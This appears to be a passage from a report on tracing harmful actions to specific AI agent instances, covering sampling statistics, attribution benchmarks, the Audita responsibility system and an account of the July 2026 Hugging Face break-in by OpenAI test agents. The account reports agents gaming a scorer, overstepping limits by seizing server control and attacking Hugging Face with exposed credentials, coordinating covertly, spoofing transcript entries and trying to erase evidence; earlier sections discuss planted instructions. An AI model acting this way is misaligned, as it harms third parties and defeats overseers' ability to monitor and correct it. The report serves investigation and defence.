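*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the estimate even more pessimistic. If an auditor reads 3,000 clean records from each of 20 instances and averages their limits, the result is still one in 1,000. Pooling the 60,000 records gives one in 20,000, which is the right figure for the account as a whole, though it could hide one bad instance among 19 good ones.

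### Comparing 5,000 accounts

Instead of waiting for complaints, the platform could count the harmful records in each account's sample and investigate the accounts with the most. Suppose a classifier labels an average of 0.1 records per account per day as harmful, and that this is ordinary background noise that affects every account equally. If the records occur independently, the count $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of three or more on one day is

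$$P(N \ge 3) = 1 - e^{-0.1}\left(1 + 0.1 + \frac{0.1^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.00015$$

For one account chosen in advance, three records would be striking. But the platform is checking 5,000 accounts every day, which gives chance many opportunities (all calculated):

| Records needed for a flag | Accounts wrongly flagged per day | Accounts wrongly flagged in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476 | about 14,300 |
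| 2 | 23 | about 700 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of three, the odds are thousands to one against a particular account being flagged by coincidence on a given day. But with 5,000 accounts, at least one would be flagged by coincidence on most days, so an investigator who looked only at the flagged account would overestimate the evidence against it.

Raising the threshold to four nearly eliminates false flags but misses more of the accounts that should be flagged. Even at three, an account whose agents do ten times as much harm as the average is flagged on only 8% of days. If ten accounts were that bad, the platform would flag about 0.8 of them and 0.8 innocent accounts a day, so about half the flags would be right.

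Counting over a longer period works much better. In 30 days, an ordinary account should have three harmful records and a ten-times-worse account should have 30. A threshold of 12 would wrongly flag about 0.4 accounts a month instead of 23, and would catch the worse account more than 99.9% of the time (calculated). However, the worse account may run for weeks before anybody looks at it.

The comparison must also adjust for traffic, because an account with ten times the usual traffic and the same sampling rate has ten times the expected count without being any worse. If the platform samples whole tasks, it should count tasks instead of records, because one task can produce several harmful records. Before acting on a flag, the platform should check the account's next few days, because the day that triggered the flag is bound to look unusual.

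### How sure to be before acting

Decision theory offers a way to set the standard of proof. Let $B$ be the harm that an action prevents if the account is guilty, and $C$ the harm it causes if the account is innocent. Acting is worthwhile on average when the probability of guilt $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If wrongly suspending an account is nine times as bad as leaving a guilty one running, the provider should be at least 90% sure the account is guilty before suspending it. If reading a session does 300 times less harm than missing the culprit, a 0.3% probability that the session is the culprit's is enough to justify reading it.

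A provider could apply four standards. The percentages below are proposals, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from them, assuming one session in 20,000 is responsible.

| Action | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look closer: preserve the records and have a person read them | 0.3% | 60 | One match at the looser setting |
| Throttle: slow the account down, or hold its outgoing messages | 20% | 5,000 | Two matches in three stricter rounds, with few decoy matches |
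| Suspend | 90% | 180,000 | The same, plus the harmful email in the session's outputs |
| Accuse: name the operator to the customer or a court | 99% | 2 million | A match on an exact string or file digest, a second party's log that agrees, and a reply from the account holder |

At ten minutes per session, reading the 301 matches from the looser search would take about 50 hours, while reading the 41 from the stricter search would take about seven. People who read hundreds of innocent sessions may also stop paying attention. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

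The proposed standard for accusing somebody requires more than a high probability, because a probability can be high without any evidence specific to the person accused. Suppose 19 of an account's 20 instances, each started by a different employee, sent out stolen files yesterday, and no record shows which 19. Each employee's instance is 95% likely to have done it. Stopping all 20 instances would be reasonable, but most people would object to disciplining any one employee on that evidence. Philosophers call this the puzzle of naked statistical evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a key challenge for those who want to reduce proof to probability. The investigator should look for evidence that would differ if the accused employee's instance were the innocent one, such as a record of the outgoing file.

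Forensic scientists separate the strength of the evidence from the decision about guilt. Under a European guideline, they should compare hypotheses and report a likelihood ratio, usually in words such as "much more probable". The Netherlands Forensic Institute says in *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) that it has worked this way since 2010. According to a summary published by NIST, the US standards agency, the examiner assesses the value of the findings and gives no opinion on which hypothesis is true. SWGDAM (2025), a North American group of DNA specialists, approved guidelines last year that also cover how to report likelihood ratios.

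A model provider could do the same. It might tell the authority that a match is about 64 times as probable if the session read the canaries as if it didn't, and say what data that figure came from. The authority would then add its other evidence, such as the mail server's log, so that the two don't both count the same evidence. Reporting the ratio also makes it harder to present "1.5% false matches" to a court as 98.5% certainty.

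### Weak evidence and severe harm

Acting early is most justified when the harm is large and still under way. Suppose, with invented costs, that an agent is breaking into hospital systems and will cause $10 million of damage unless stopped, while a wrongful suspension costs an innocent operator $10,000. By the formula, a probability of 0.1% is enough to suspend, so waiting for 90% certainty would make little sense. One match at the looser setting gives 0.3%. Suspending all 301 matching sessions would cost the innocent operators about $3 million and prevent an expected $9.6 million of damage.

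However, this calculation assumes the complaint is real. If only one such complaint in ten is real, the expected benefit falls below $1 million while the cost stays at $3 million. A competitor or a nervous official can always describe a harm as severe. Some of the 300 innocent agents may also be doing work that is expensive to interrupt, perhaps for another hospital, so $10,000 could be far too low for them.

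A provider that acted on 100 such complaints a year would wrongly suspend about 30,000 sessions, and operators would probably start moving important work elsewhere. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma with hacking alarms, where acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond.

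Temporarily holding the matching sessions' tool calls is a cheaper action that can avoid much of the disagreement. If a five-hour hold cost $100 per session, holding all 301 would cost about $30,000. That would be worthwhile even if only one complaint in ten were real, provided the hold stopped the attack. Ten people could read the 301 sessions in those five hours and release the ones unrelated to the attack. The hold should end automatically, because otherwise a provider with a backlog would be suspending accounts on a 0.3% chance that each was responsible. Severe harm doesn't justify a lower standard for accusing anybody, since naming an operator doesn't stop its agent any sooner.

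## From the instance that acted to those responsible

Suppose the evidence is strong enough to conclude that instance 48213, the mail agent, sent the customer's file. The operator now knows which copy to stop, but the agent may only have carried out somebody else's mistake or plan. The mail tool's record could look the same in all four of these cases:

| Why the mail agent sent the file | Records that would show it |
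|---|---|
| Planning agent 48190 gave it the wrong address | The planning agent's output contains the address, but nothing it had read does |
| A web page contained a planted instruction | The stored model input contains the page, with the address in it |
| Version 12 of the configuration copies every invoice to an outside address | Version 12 itself, and the same copies from other instances running it |
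| A manager ordered it | The original request, or a change to the agent's instructions under the manager's login |

The investigator can start by finding where the recipient's address first appeared. If it was in the planning agent's message, the investigator can then check what the planning agent had read, because the planted page may have misled that agent instead. If the address appears nowhere in either agent's input, one of the models probably made it up.

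An operator who suspects a configuration fault can give the stored input to version 11 several times. If version 11 never sends the file and version 12 usually does, the configuration change caused the difference.

A dishonest operator could disguise an order as an attack by planting the instruction on a page it controls and then blaming a stranger. The investigator would need to know who runs the page and why an agent that was sending invoices opened it.

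Causes can also combine. The page may have supplied the address, and rule 7 let the email go out without a person's approval. If either had been different, the file might not have been sent.

### Finding the decisive step automatically

An agent's history can be long, so researchers have tried to automate this search. Most of their work concerns task failures, such as wrong answers, rather than harm to outsiders. The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by groups of agents. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), 58 of the logs come from a hand-built system called Magentic-One and 126 from teams that another program assembled. Experts labelled the "decisive error" in each run, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed, and the agent that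 took that step.

Du and Chen (2026) report in *Audita* that the best early methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Picking a step at random would be right about as often, at about 14.4% (calculated from the random scores that Liao and colleagues give for the two parts).

Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best scores of 2026, with 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. Its method maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps backwards and forwards through the map. In one example, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the total at step 19 is wrong. The ranking was correct, and the method correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error. Liao and colleagues take a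 similar approach with an older model, GPT-4o, and score about 69% for the agent and 45% for the step over the whole benchmark (calculated).

Some of the improvement comes from newer models. Binary search, an early method that repeatedly asks a model which half of the log contains the error, finds the exact step 31.5% of the time with the model behind Deng and colleagues' best scores. Getting close to the step is much easier than finding it exactly. Asking that model one question about the whole log gets within three steps 68.5% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the full method. The single question may be nearly as useful to an investigator who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

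A method can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built cases but found the right step in only 6.9%.

Scores are higher on Who&When Pro, a successor that *CatchBench* (2026) describes as 12,326 runs with deliberately inserted errors. Deng and colleagues find 80.3% of the faulty steps in 300 of its text runs. But asking a single question about the whole log finds 69.7% there and only 17.9% on the original benchmark, so inserted errors are probably much easier to spot than natural ones.

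### Is there one decisive step?

The labels themselves depend on a convention about which agent is responsible. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, Who&When's definition assigns responsibility to the agent that invented the fact. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the checker, because the task could still have succeeded until the check failed. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of Who&When runs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error and was not labelled as responsible.

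*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that the position of the labelled step can also distort the scores. If most labelled errors come early, a program that always names an early step will score well without reading anything. The paper therefore measures how much a method improves on a guess based only on position.

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of missing information, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. With complete records, their method found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs, these fell to 56% and 19%. Removing the task instructions and configuration as well lowered them to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because its logs contain only what the agents wrote. These experiments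 removed whole types of information from every step, so they don't show what happens when a log includes only one step in ten.

### Asking a question about one action

The customer's file left the platform in a task that finished normally, so there may be no obvious failed step. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) describes a program that starts from an action instead. Given the agent's history, the action and a question about it, the program returns the step where the answer first appeared and the later steps that carried it to the action. Two questions about the same email can therefore have different answers.

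To test this, they built a set of 1,396 questions from simulated customer-service conversations and simulated attacks on agents. Their method uses three small models, so it doesn't need access to the model that acted. Each compares the real action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question, such as sending the file without choosing that address. It then calculates which words in the history most affect the choice between the two, and gives more weight to words related to the question. If the three models identify different sources, a fourth selects from their top candidates.

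On 1,041 questions that they had set aside for testing, the method found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models they tried, managed 60.4%. Accuracy varied widely with the type of question (the email questions are invented):

| Type | Question about the email | Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | Which instruction led the agent to send the file? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
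| Policy | Which rule governed the email? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Spread of a failure | Which earlier error led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Origin of a value | Where did the address come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |

Both methods are very good at finding planted instructions, at least in simulated attacks. The new method is weakest at finding where the address came from, which would help most with the file. In 73.3% of its errors on such questions, it returned a later mention of the value instead of the first. For an exact address, a plain text search for the earliest mention might work better than either method.

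Reviewers can also disagree about the right answer. They flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was plausible, then agreed on one source for each after discussion. Liu and colleagues warn that their results describe evidence in the visible history and don't "assign responsibility to individuals". They add that the results don't establish what happened inside the model that acted, and should support human judgement rather than replace it.

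### How Audita calculates responsibility

Audita, a system that Du and Chen designed for fleets of robots under AI control, does try to measure responsibility. They say that it could also work for purely digital agents. It needs special records, because each participant (an agent, a tool or a person) has to send every message in this form:

$$m = (a, \pi, C, \varphi, \sigma)$$

Here $a$ is the author, $\pi$ the content, $C$ a list of the messages that led the author to act, $\varphi$ the effect the author expects, and $\sigma$ the author's signature. The mail agent's message might contain the order to send the file, cite the planning agent's instruction, and state that the file is expected to arrive at the outside address. A recorder stores the messages in a tamper-evident log.

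After an incident, the investigation has five steps:

1. The investigator defines the harm, for example "the file reached an outside address".
2. The software checks the signatures and citations, then follows the citations back from the harm.
3. It drops any message whose effect never reached the harm, such as an order that somebody cancelled in time. Du and Chen call this the production gate.
4. It looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages without which the harm would not have happened. A required action that nobody took, such as an approval check, can also belong to a set.
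5. It reruns the incident without those messages, and reports them as a cause only if the harm disappears or becomes sufficiently less likely.

This rerun is a counterfactual replay. The degree of responsibility for a set is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of messages or omissions in the set, and $|W|$ is the number of other facts that the test must hold fixed. $W$ matters when removing one cause would trigger a backup. If a second agent would have sent the file as soon as the first one failed, the test could hold "the second agent did not send it" fixed. In all of Du and Chen's own scenarios $W$ is empty, so the degree is simply one divided by the size of the set. A participant who appears in several sets gets the highest of their degrees.

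### Two commands, each sufficient

Suppose two planning agents, 48190 and 48191, both tell the mail agent to send the file to the outside address. Either instruction would have been enough. The mail agent sends one email and cites both.

| Message removed | Does the file still leave? |
|---|---|
| 48190's instruction | Yes |
| 48191's instruction | Yes |
| Both instructions | No |
| The mail agent's order | No |

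A test that removes one instruction at a time would clear both planning agents. But the file stays if both instructions are removed, so they form a set of two, and each planner gets $1/(2+0)$, or one half. The mail agent's order forms a set of its own, so the mail agent gets 1. The degrees add up to 2 rather than 1 because they are not shares of the blame. Audita can also label the mail agent a "conduit" if it only passed on what it received.

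If 48191's instruction had never reached the mail agent, 48190 would get 1 and 48191 would get 0. The planners' transcript could be identical in both cases. Audita distinguishes the cases by the citations and by whether the effect arrived.

This relies heavily on the citations, and a language model may not be able to identify which of its inputs made it act. The harness could cite everything the model had read, but more candidates make the calculation much slower. Du and Chen measured 0.9 seconds for eight interacting candidates and 62 seconds for 14, so the time roughly doubled with each added candidate. At that rate, 20 candidates would take over an hour (calculated).

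### Assumptions, forgeries and deletions

Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- **The system can run again exactly.** This requires the same model, settings and surroundings. With a model that a provider hosts, the software can only repeat the run many times and estimate how much the risk falls.
- **All influence between participants passes through the recorded channel.** A phone call or a change to a shared file doesn't appear in the messages.
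- **Nobody has stolen a signing key.** A participant may use its own key maliciously, but the signature then correctly identifies it.

The example platform would not meet the first condition, because a separate provider hosts the model. A planted instruction would probably violate the second, since a web page doesn't sign messages. Audita could then show that the mail agent broke a rule, but not that the page's author was responsible.

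Under these assumptions, a forged message fails the signature check and doesn't change the result. In all 450 tests, forgeries led to an innocent participant being blamed when an unsigned copy of the log was used, but they didn't change the result from the signed log.

The software can detect deleted messages if the recorder had already sealed them into the log. It then considers every combination of missing messages that fits the remaining evidence and reports a range for each participant's degree. If somebody deletes 48191's instruction, 48190's degree changes from one half to "between one half and 1". A deletion can't raise the lower end of the range for a participant whose own messages are all intact, and it can't bring a culprit's upper end below the degree that the full record established. In 450 deletion tests, the range always included the true degree, and the software reported who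 had written each missing message.

A participant can still make an innocent one a cause of the harm without altering the log. It could decide to do harm only if the innocent participant sends it a message, and then cite that message. The message is harmless, but it is a cause because the harm wouldn't have happened without it. Du and Chen tried this and a related trick in 600 simulated incidents, and the innocent participant's degree rose to 1 in all of them. Audita never found that participant culpable, though, because it also requires proof that the accused broke a rule.

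### What the experiments show

Du and Chen first tested groups of language-model agents on school mathematics problems. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. A language model reading the log had an error of 0.589, while Audita had an error of 0.159 without seeing the correct answers. A simpler mathematical method, based on Shapley values from game theory, had an error of 0.223 but beat Audita when the agents used the smallest model. In 138 of 145 harmful incidents, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with the agent that combined the answers, so naming only one agent would have been incomplete.

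They also simulated more than 1,000 robot incidents, basing the structure of most on public accident records. Audita's error was zero, and it assigned no responsibility in 300 cases where nobody was responsible. The language models named a culprit in every one of those cases, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer.

The zero shows only that the software correctly calculates Audita's definition of responsibility, because the true degrees came from that same definition. It doesn't show that a court or the injured person would accept the definition. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, while the best of three standard methods using the same model reached 51.1%.

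### What sampling does to the calculation

Du and Chen studied deleted records, not sampled ones, but their rule for missing messages also applies to messages that a sample left out. Suppose the mail agent's order survived, the operator kept each planner's instruction with a 10% chance, and the log still shows that the missing messages existed. The possible results for planner 48190 are (all calculated):

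| Instructions that survived | Chance | 48190's degree |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | one half |
| Only 48190's | 9% | one half to 1 |
| Only 48191's | 9% | 0 to one half |
| Neither | 81% | 0 to 1 |

A range from 0 to 1 leaves 48190's part in the leak undetermined. Trace-consistent sampling at 10% would give the exact answer in one case in ten, but in the other nine the log would not include even the mail agent's order.

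Keeping all consequential actions and 0.1% of the rest is more misleading. The email's record survives, but both planners' instructions are missing about 99.8% of the time. The mail agent then has a firm degree of 1, while everyone earlier in the chain has a range from 0 to 1. Someone who looked only at firm findings would nearly always blame the last agent to act. Saving the few messages before each consequential action would largely prevent this.

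Sampling also weakens Audita's warning about deletions, because a deliberately deleted record looks like one the sampling rule dropped. And the replay can't rerun a step whose input the operator discarded.

Influence outside the recorded channel doesn't widen the range, because nothing indicates that it is missing. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between participants off the channel, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility on average. It never overstated anyone's responsibility in those 1,200 simulations, but a participant whose influence was unrecorded could look innocent.

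### Involvement, breach and liability

A participant can be a cause of the leak without having done anything wrong. The mail agent may have followed every rule, just as a postal worker can deliver a stolen document without knowing it. It's also possible to break a rule without causing the harm, as planner 48191 did in the version where its instruction never arrived. Audita reports causation and rule-breaking separately and calls a participant culpable only if both apply.

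Legal liability is a further question. Du and Chen borrow the structure of negligence law (duty, breach, causation and harm), but they offer the result as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a division of legal liability. The customer has to find a person or company that the law holds answerable for the instance. The possibilities differ in the four cases, and would also depend on the country and the contracts:

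| Cause of the leak | Possible breach of duty | Whom the customer might pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent's wrong address | The planning agent didn't check the address | The operator |
| Planted instruction | The page's author attacked the agent, and the operator may have had too few safeguards | The page's author, if anyone can find them, and perhaps the operator |
| Faulty configuration | Somebody released version 12 without testing it | The operator, or a vendor that supplied the configuration |
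| Manager's order | The manager had no right to share the file | The operator, and perhaps the manager |

Honest mistakes are the hardest to judge. Suppose the planning agent checked the address as its rules required, but two customers had the same name and it chose the wrong one. Du and Chen prove that if agents can follow every rule and still cause harm by mistake, no test that uses only the record can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every harmful error. Audita clears the agent that followed the rules, but the customer could still have a claim against the operator.

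A finding of breach also depends on which rules apply. When Du and Chen changed the rules but not the causal facts, the finding about who was culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents. They therefore say that every verdict should state the standard behind it. On the example platform, the operator would probably write the rules, and could make them so loose that its agents almost never broke one. If the verdict stated those rules, the customer could argue that the operator should have required a person's approval before any customer's file left the company.

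## A worked investigation: the agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, raised most of the same problems as the invented example of the email with the customer's file. Investigators took a week to establish whose agents were responsible, and another five weeks to publish an account of which runs had taken part.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. OpenAI deployed the agents and hosted their models, so it was both operator and provider. It had meant to isolate each run from the internet and from the other runs.

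### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used these to reconstruct a timeline, list the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoys. It still didn't know which model had powered the agents, or even whether that model was hosted or downloadable. It had no suspect when it reported the intrusion to the police.

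Many of the traces led to bystanders. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face's own users had left exposed online, so those logins would be recorded under the users' names. They also sent traffic through a hacked sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had rented. Some requests came directly from an OpenAI server, and Hugging Face's systems rejected some of these as bot traffic. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its address probably didn't look suspicious.

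Hugging Face also had trouble reading the log. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed to analyse, so it used a downloadable model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

It was also hard to infer the agents' motives from the log. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later analysis in which Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions. The company believed that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, could also read the agents' written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and about 30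 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. A language model classified these motives and the investigators didn't check its work closely, but Hugging Face's theory seems to have been only partly right.

### The link on 20 July

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network, but nothing in the alert connected it to Hugging Face.

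While investigating, OpenAI found that its agents had been storing files in somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI reported them to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies compared what they had:

| Evidence | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew | How the match could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Its agents had stored them | It had already replaced two of them after the break-in | Two attackers could have found the same exposed credentials |
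| Storage account | Its agents had used it | The same account appeared in its investigation | The account's own login was exposed online |
| Server name | It belonged to Artifactory, OpenAI's internal server for software packages | The name appeared in its investigation | An attacker could have copied the name, but would have had to know it |

OpenAI says only that the matching credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident, which seems right. The storage account adds less evidence than it appears to, because some of its files were public. A stranger who found them might have taken the credentials from there, which would give both matches the same innocent explanation. The server name is harder to explain innocently.

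The companies made the link within a day of exchanging details, without having to plant a canary or search a provider's logs by account. But the alert that led OpenAI to the files came from activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the link.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. After an alert on 27 June, its staff found an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. Until then, many research runs had shared one login to that server, much as the 20 instances shared one mail password. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It says its incident response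 leaders hadn't understood the message board's significance.

OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. OpenAI later described the second in a technical report as a research model it never intended to release, and said it did most of the damage. Wijk and colleagues put that model's share of the agents in the attack at about 95%. These accounts identified the company and the models, but not the individual runs.

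### From tens of thousands of runs to 1,300

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents since 7 July. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could create folders on Artifactory that other agents could see, and began writing messages as folder names. The investigators received a copy of about 1.2 million of these entries, most of them fragments of files. Put back together, the entries made more than 70,000 messages and files.

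A transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the author of only three. OpenAI searched further and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 attack messages and could trace 25% of them, which suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

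The set therefore left out most of the attack, even though OpenAI had picked it for relevance. OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July in which either model had used the board's address. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact tool call and six more to an agent or its script.

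Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in this larger set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since 99 out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to 99.8% (calculated). The result is still very good, and other investigators could use the same method if they had a second record like the message board.

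The test measures only how well the transcripts cover the board, so it would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Some agents did exchange files through outside services. With that limitation, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

### Names, times and gaps

The agents chose their own names, often based on their task. Several agents could have the same task, so the board had a 23619B, a 23619E and a 23619F. The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task also took a name beginning with PHASEONE. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, and didn't learn it was a name until their third visit to OpenAI.

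Anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted there that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages, and at least 19 published keys, but only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages were signed. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The investigators largely solved the problem of names by using the transcripts. Without them, they would have had only the names. An agent had to include a message's text in the tool call that posted it, so the investigators could search the transcripts for the text and see which run had written it. They found that a name usually belonged to a single agent throughout.

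The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent saw a clock, and assumed that the entries in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 and then 16:00, with 400 entries between them, this method dates entry 100 to 14:30. But if one of the first 100 entries was a command that ran for an hour, and the others were evenly spaced, the true time is about 15:15 (calculated).

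OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times to test the method, and most estimates were quite accurate. Small errors still matter when investigators are trying to determine which of two agents had an idea first. The method dated one action to before the board existed, which the investigators think is a mistake.

Most transcripts were also missing some activity. Sometimes an agent's container (the isolated environment it ran in) reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory but left its messages on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent whose record had disappeared this way, and its later reasoning noted messages it didn't remember sending. Other transcripts ended too early, in one case about three and a half hours before the agent's last sampled message.

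Wijk and colleagues think they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Because the resets came in waves, the missing activity isn't a random sample. Two of the largest waves came late on 10 July and early on 11 July, close to the start of the main attack, so the losses may be worse for the hours that matter most. Some agents also tried to cause resets to erase evidence. The investigators saw no sign that they succeeded, but a successful attempt would have erased some of the evidence that it happened.

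The copy of the board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had again taken administrator control of Artifactory. The investigators consider it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out.

### Letting a model read the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, a person reading without a break would need about 150 hours for one transcript and roughly a hundred working years for all of them (calculated). The investigators had six days at OpenAI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deleting messages. The model then wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

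GPT-5.6 Sol made many errors. It left a lot of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When it searched for agents that had considered warning a human, only three to six of the ten examples it returned were real. Its results also depended on how the investigators defined a behaviour. At least 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with their own records under a strict definition, and about 50% did under looser ones.

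The model that analyzed the transcripts was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's analysis did not clearly say that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company would have been a better choice, if OpenAI had allowed one to read the transcripts.

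The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches, which also counted agents that had only looked online for Hugging Face credentials. The number is probably good enough to describe the scale of the attack, but somebody should read the flagged passage and compare it with Hugging Face's log before concluding that a particular run took part.

### What 30 trajectories show

The second PHASEONE agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of jobs, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. To measure how far this work spread, the investigators took a random sample of 30 trajectories (the records of individual runs). In nine of them, the agent had at some point received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big].

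That is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 48% (calculated). If the sample represents all 1,300 transcripts, between about 220 and 620 agents received such work. Even at the low end, the 30 trajectories show that one agent's instructions had spread very widely.

For any agent outside the sample, the result gives only a starting probability of about 30%. An investigator would have to trace 38148c's messages to learn whether that agent, which found the Hugging Face credentials, was working for PHASEONE[big]. A random sample of 30 would have had only about a 2% chance of including PHASEONE[big] itself (calculated). The investigators knew about it from searching the messages rather than sampling them.

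The 30% also doesn't measure how much of the attack PHASEONE[big] caused, because most of its jobs concerned ways to fool the scorer, and agents didn't necessarily do the jobs they received. The web version by Wijk and colleagues also includes a diagram of jobs given to "30 randomly selected downstream agents". This appears to be a different sample, drawn only from agents that had received such work, so it can't be used to estimate how many agents received it.

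### Faked entries in the transcripts

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so many looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and some succeeded. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain spoofed tool calls.

All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably higher than 7%, because their search missed several known cases, including one by the board's founder, and a careful forgery would be harder to notice than a test. An earlier search for deception, on a smaller set of transcripts, had found none of the spoofing.

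Each message also exists on the board, so matching it to a tool call doesn't depend entirely on the transcript. Other actions may have left no second record outside the agent's control.

### Who started the attack?

Wijk and colleagues' account gives a rough chain of events (times are UTC):

| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and raised it on the board |
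| 10 July, about 09:40 | 38148c | Found working credentials online and posted them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c | Used a malicious dataset to make a Hugging Face server reveal data |
| 11 July, early morning | MARB051 | Posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Ran its own code on a Hugging Face server |

The step from the first row to the second is the weakest. The investigators think MARB051 passed the search for credentials to 38148c, because 38148c's reasoning mentions reporting to "MARB". They added this inference after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check the transcripts.

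It is also unclear whether removing any one agent would have prevented the break-in. Other agents quickly repeated 38148c's technique, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. A counterfactual replay might settle the question, but OpenAI has restricted access to the research model and says that even its own researchers can't use it.

No person ordered the attack. The instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw in its assigned target. But an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken that way, and many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had unintentionally been assigned one of these targets. OpenAI chose to run the test without its usual safeguards and to continue after the June alert. It accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

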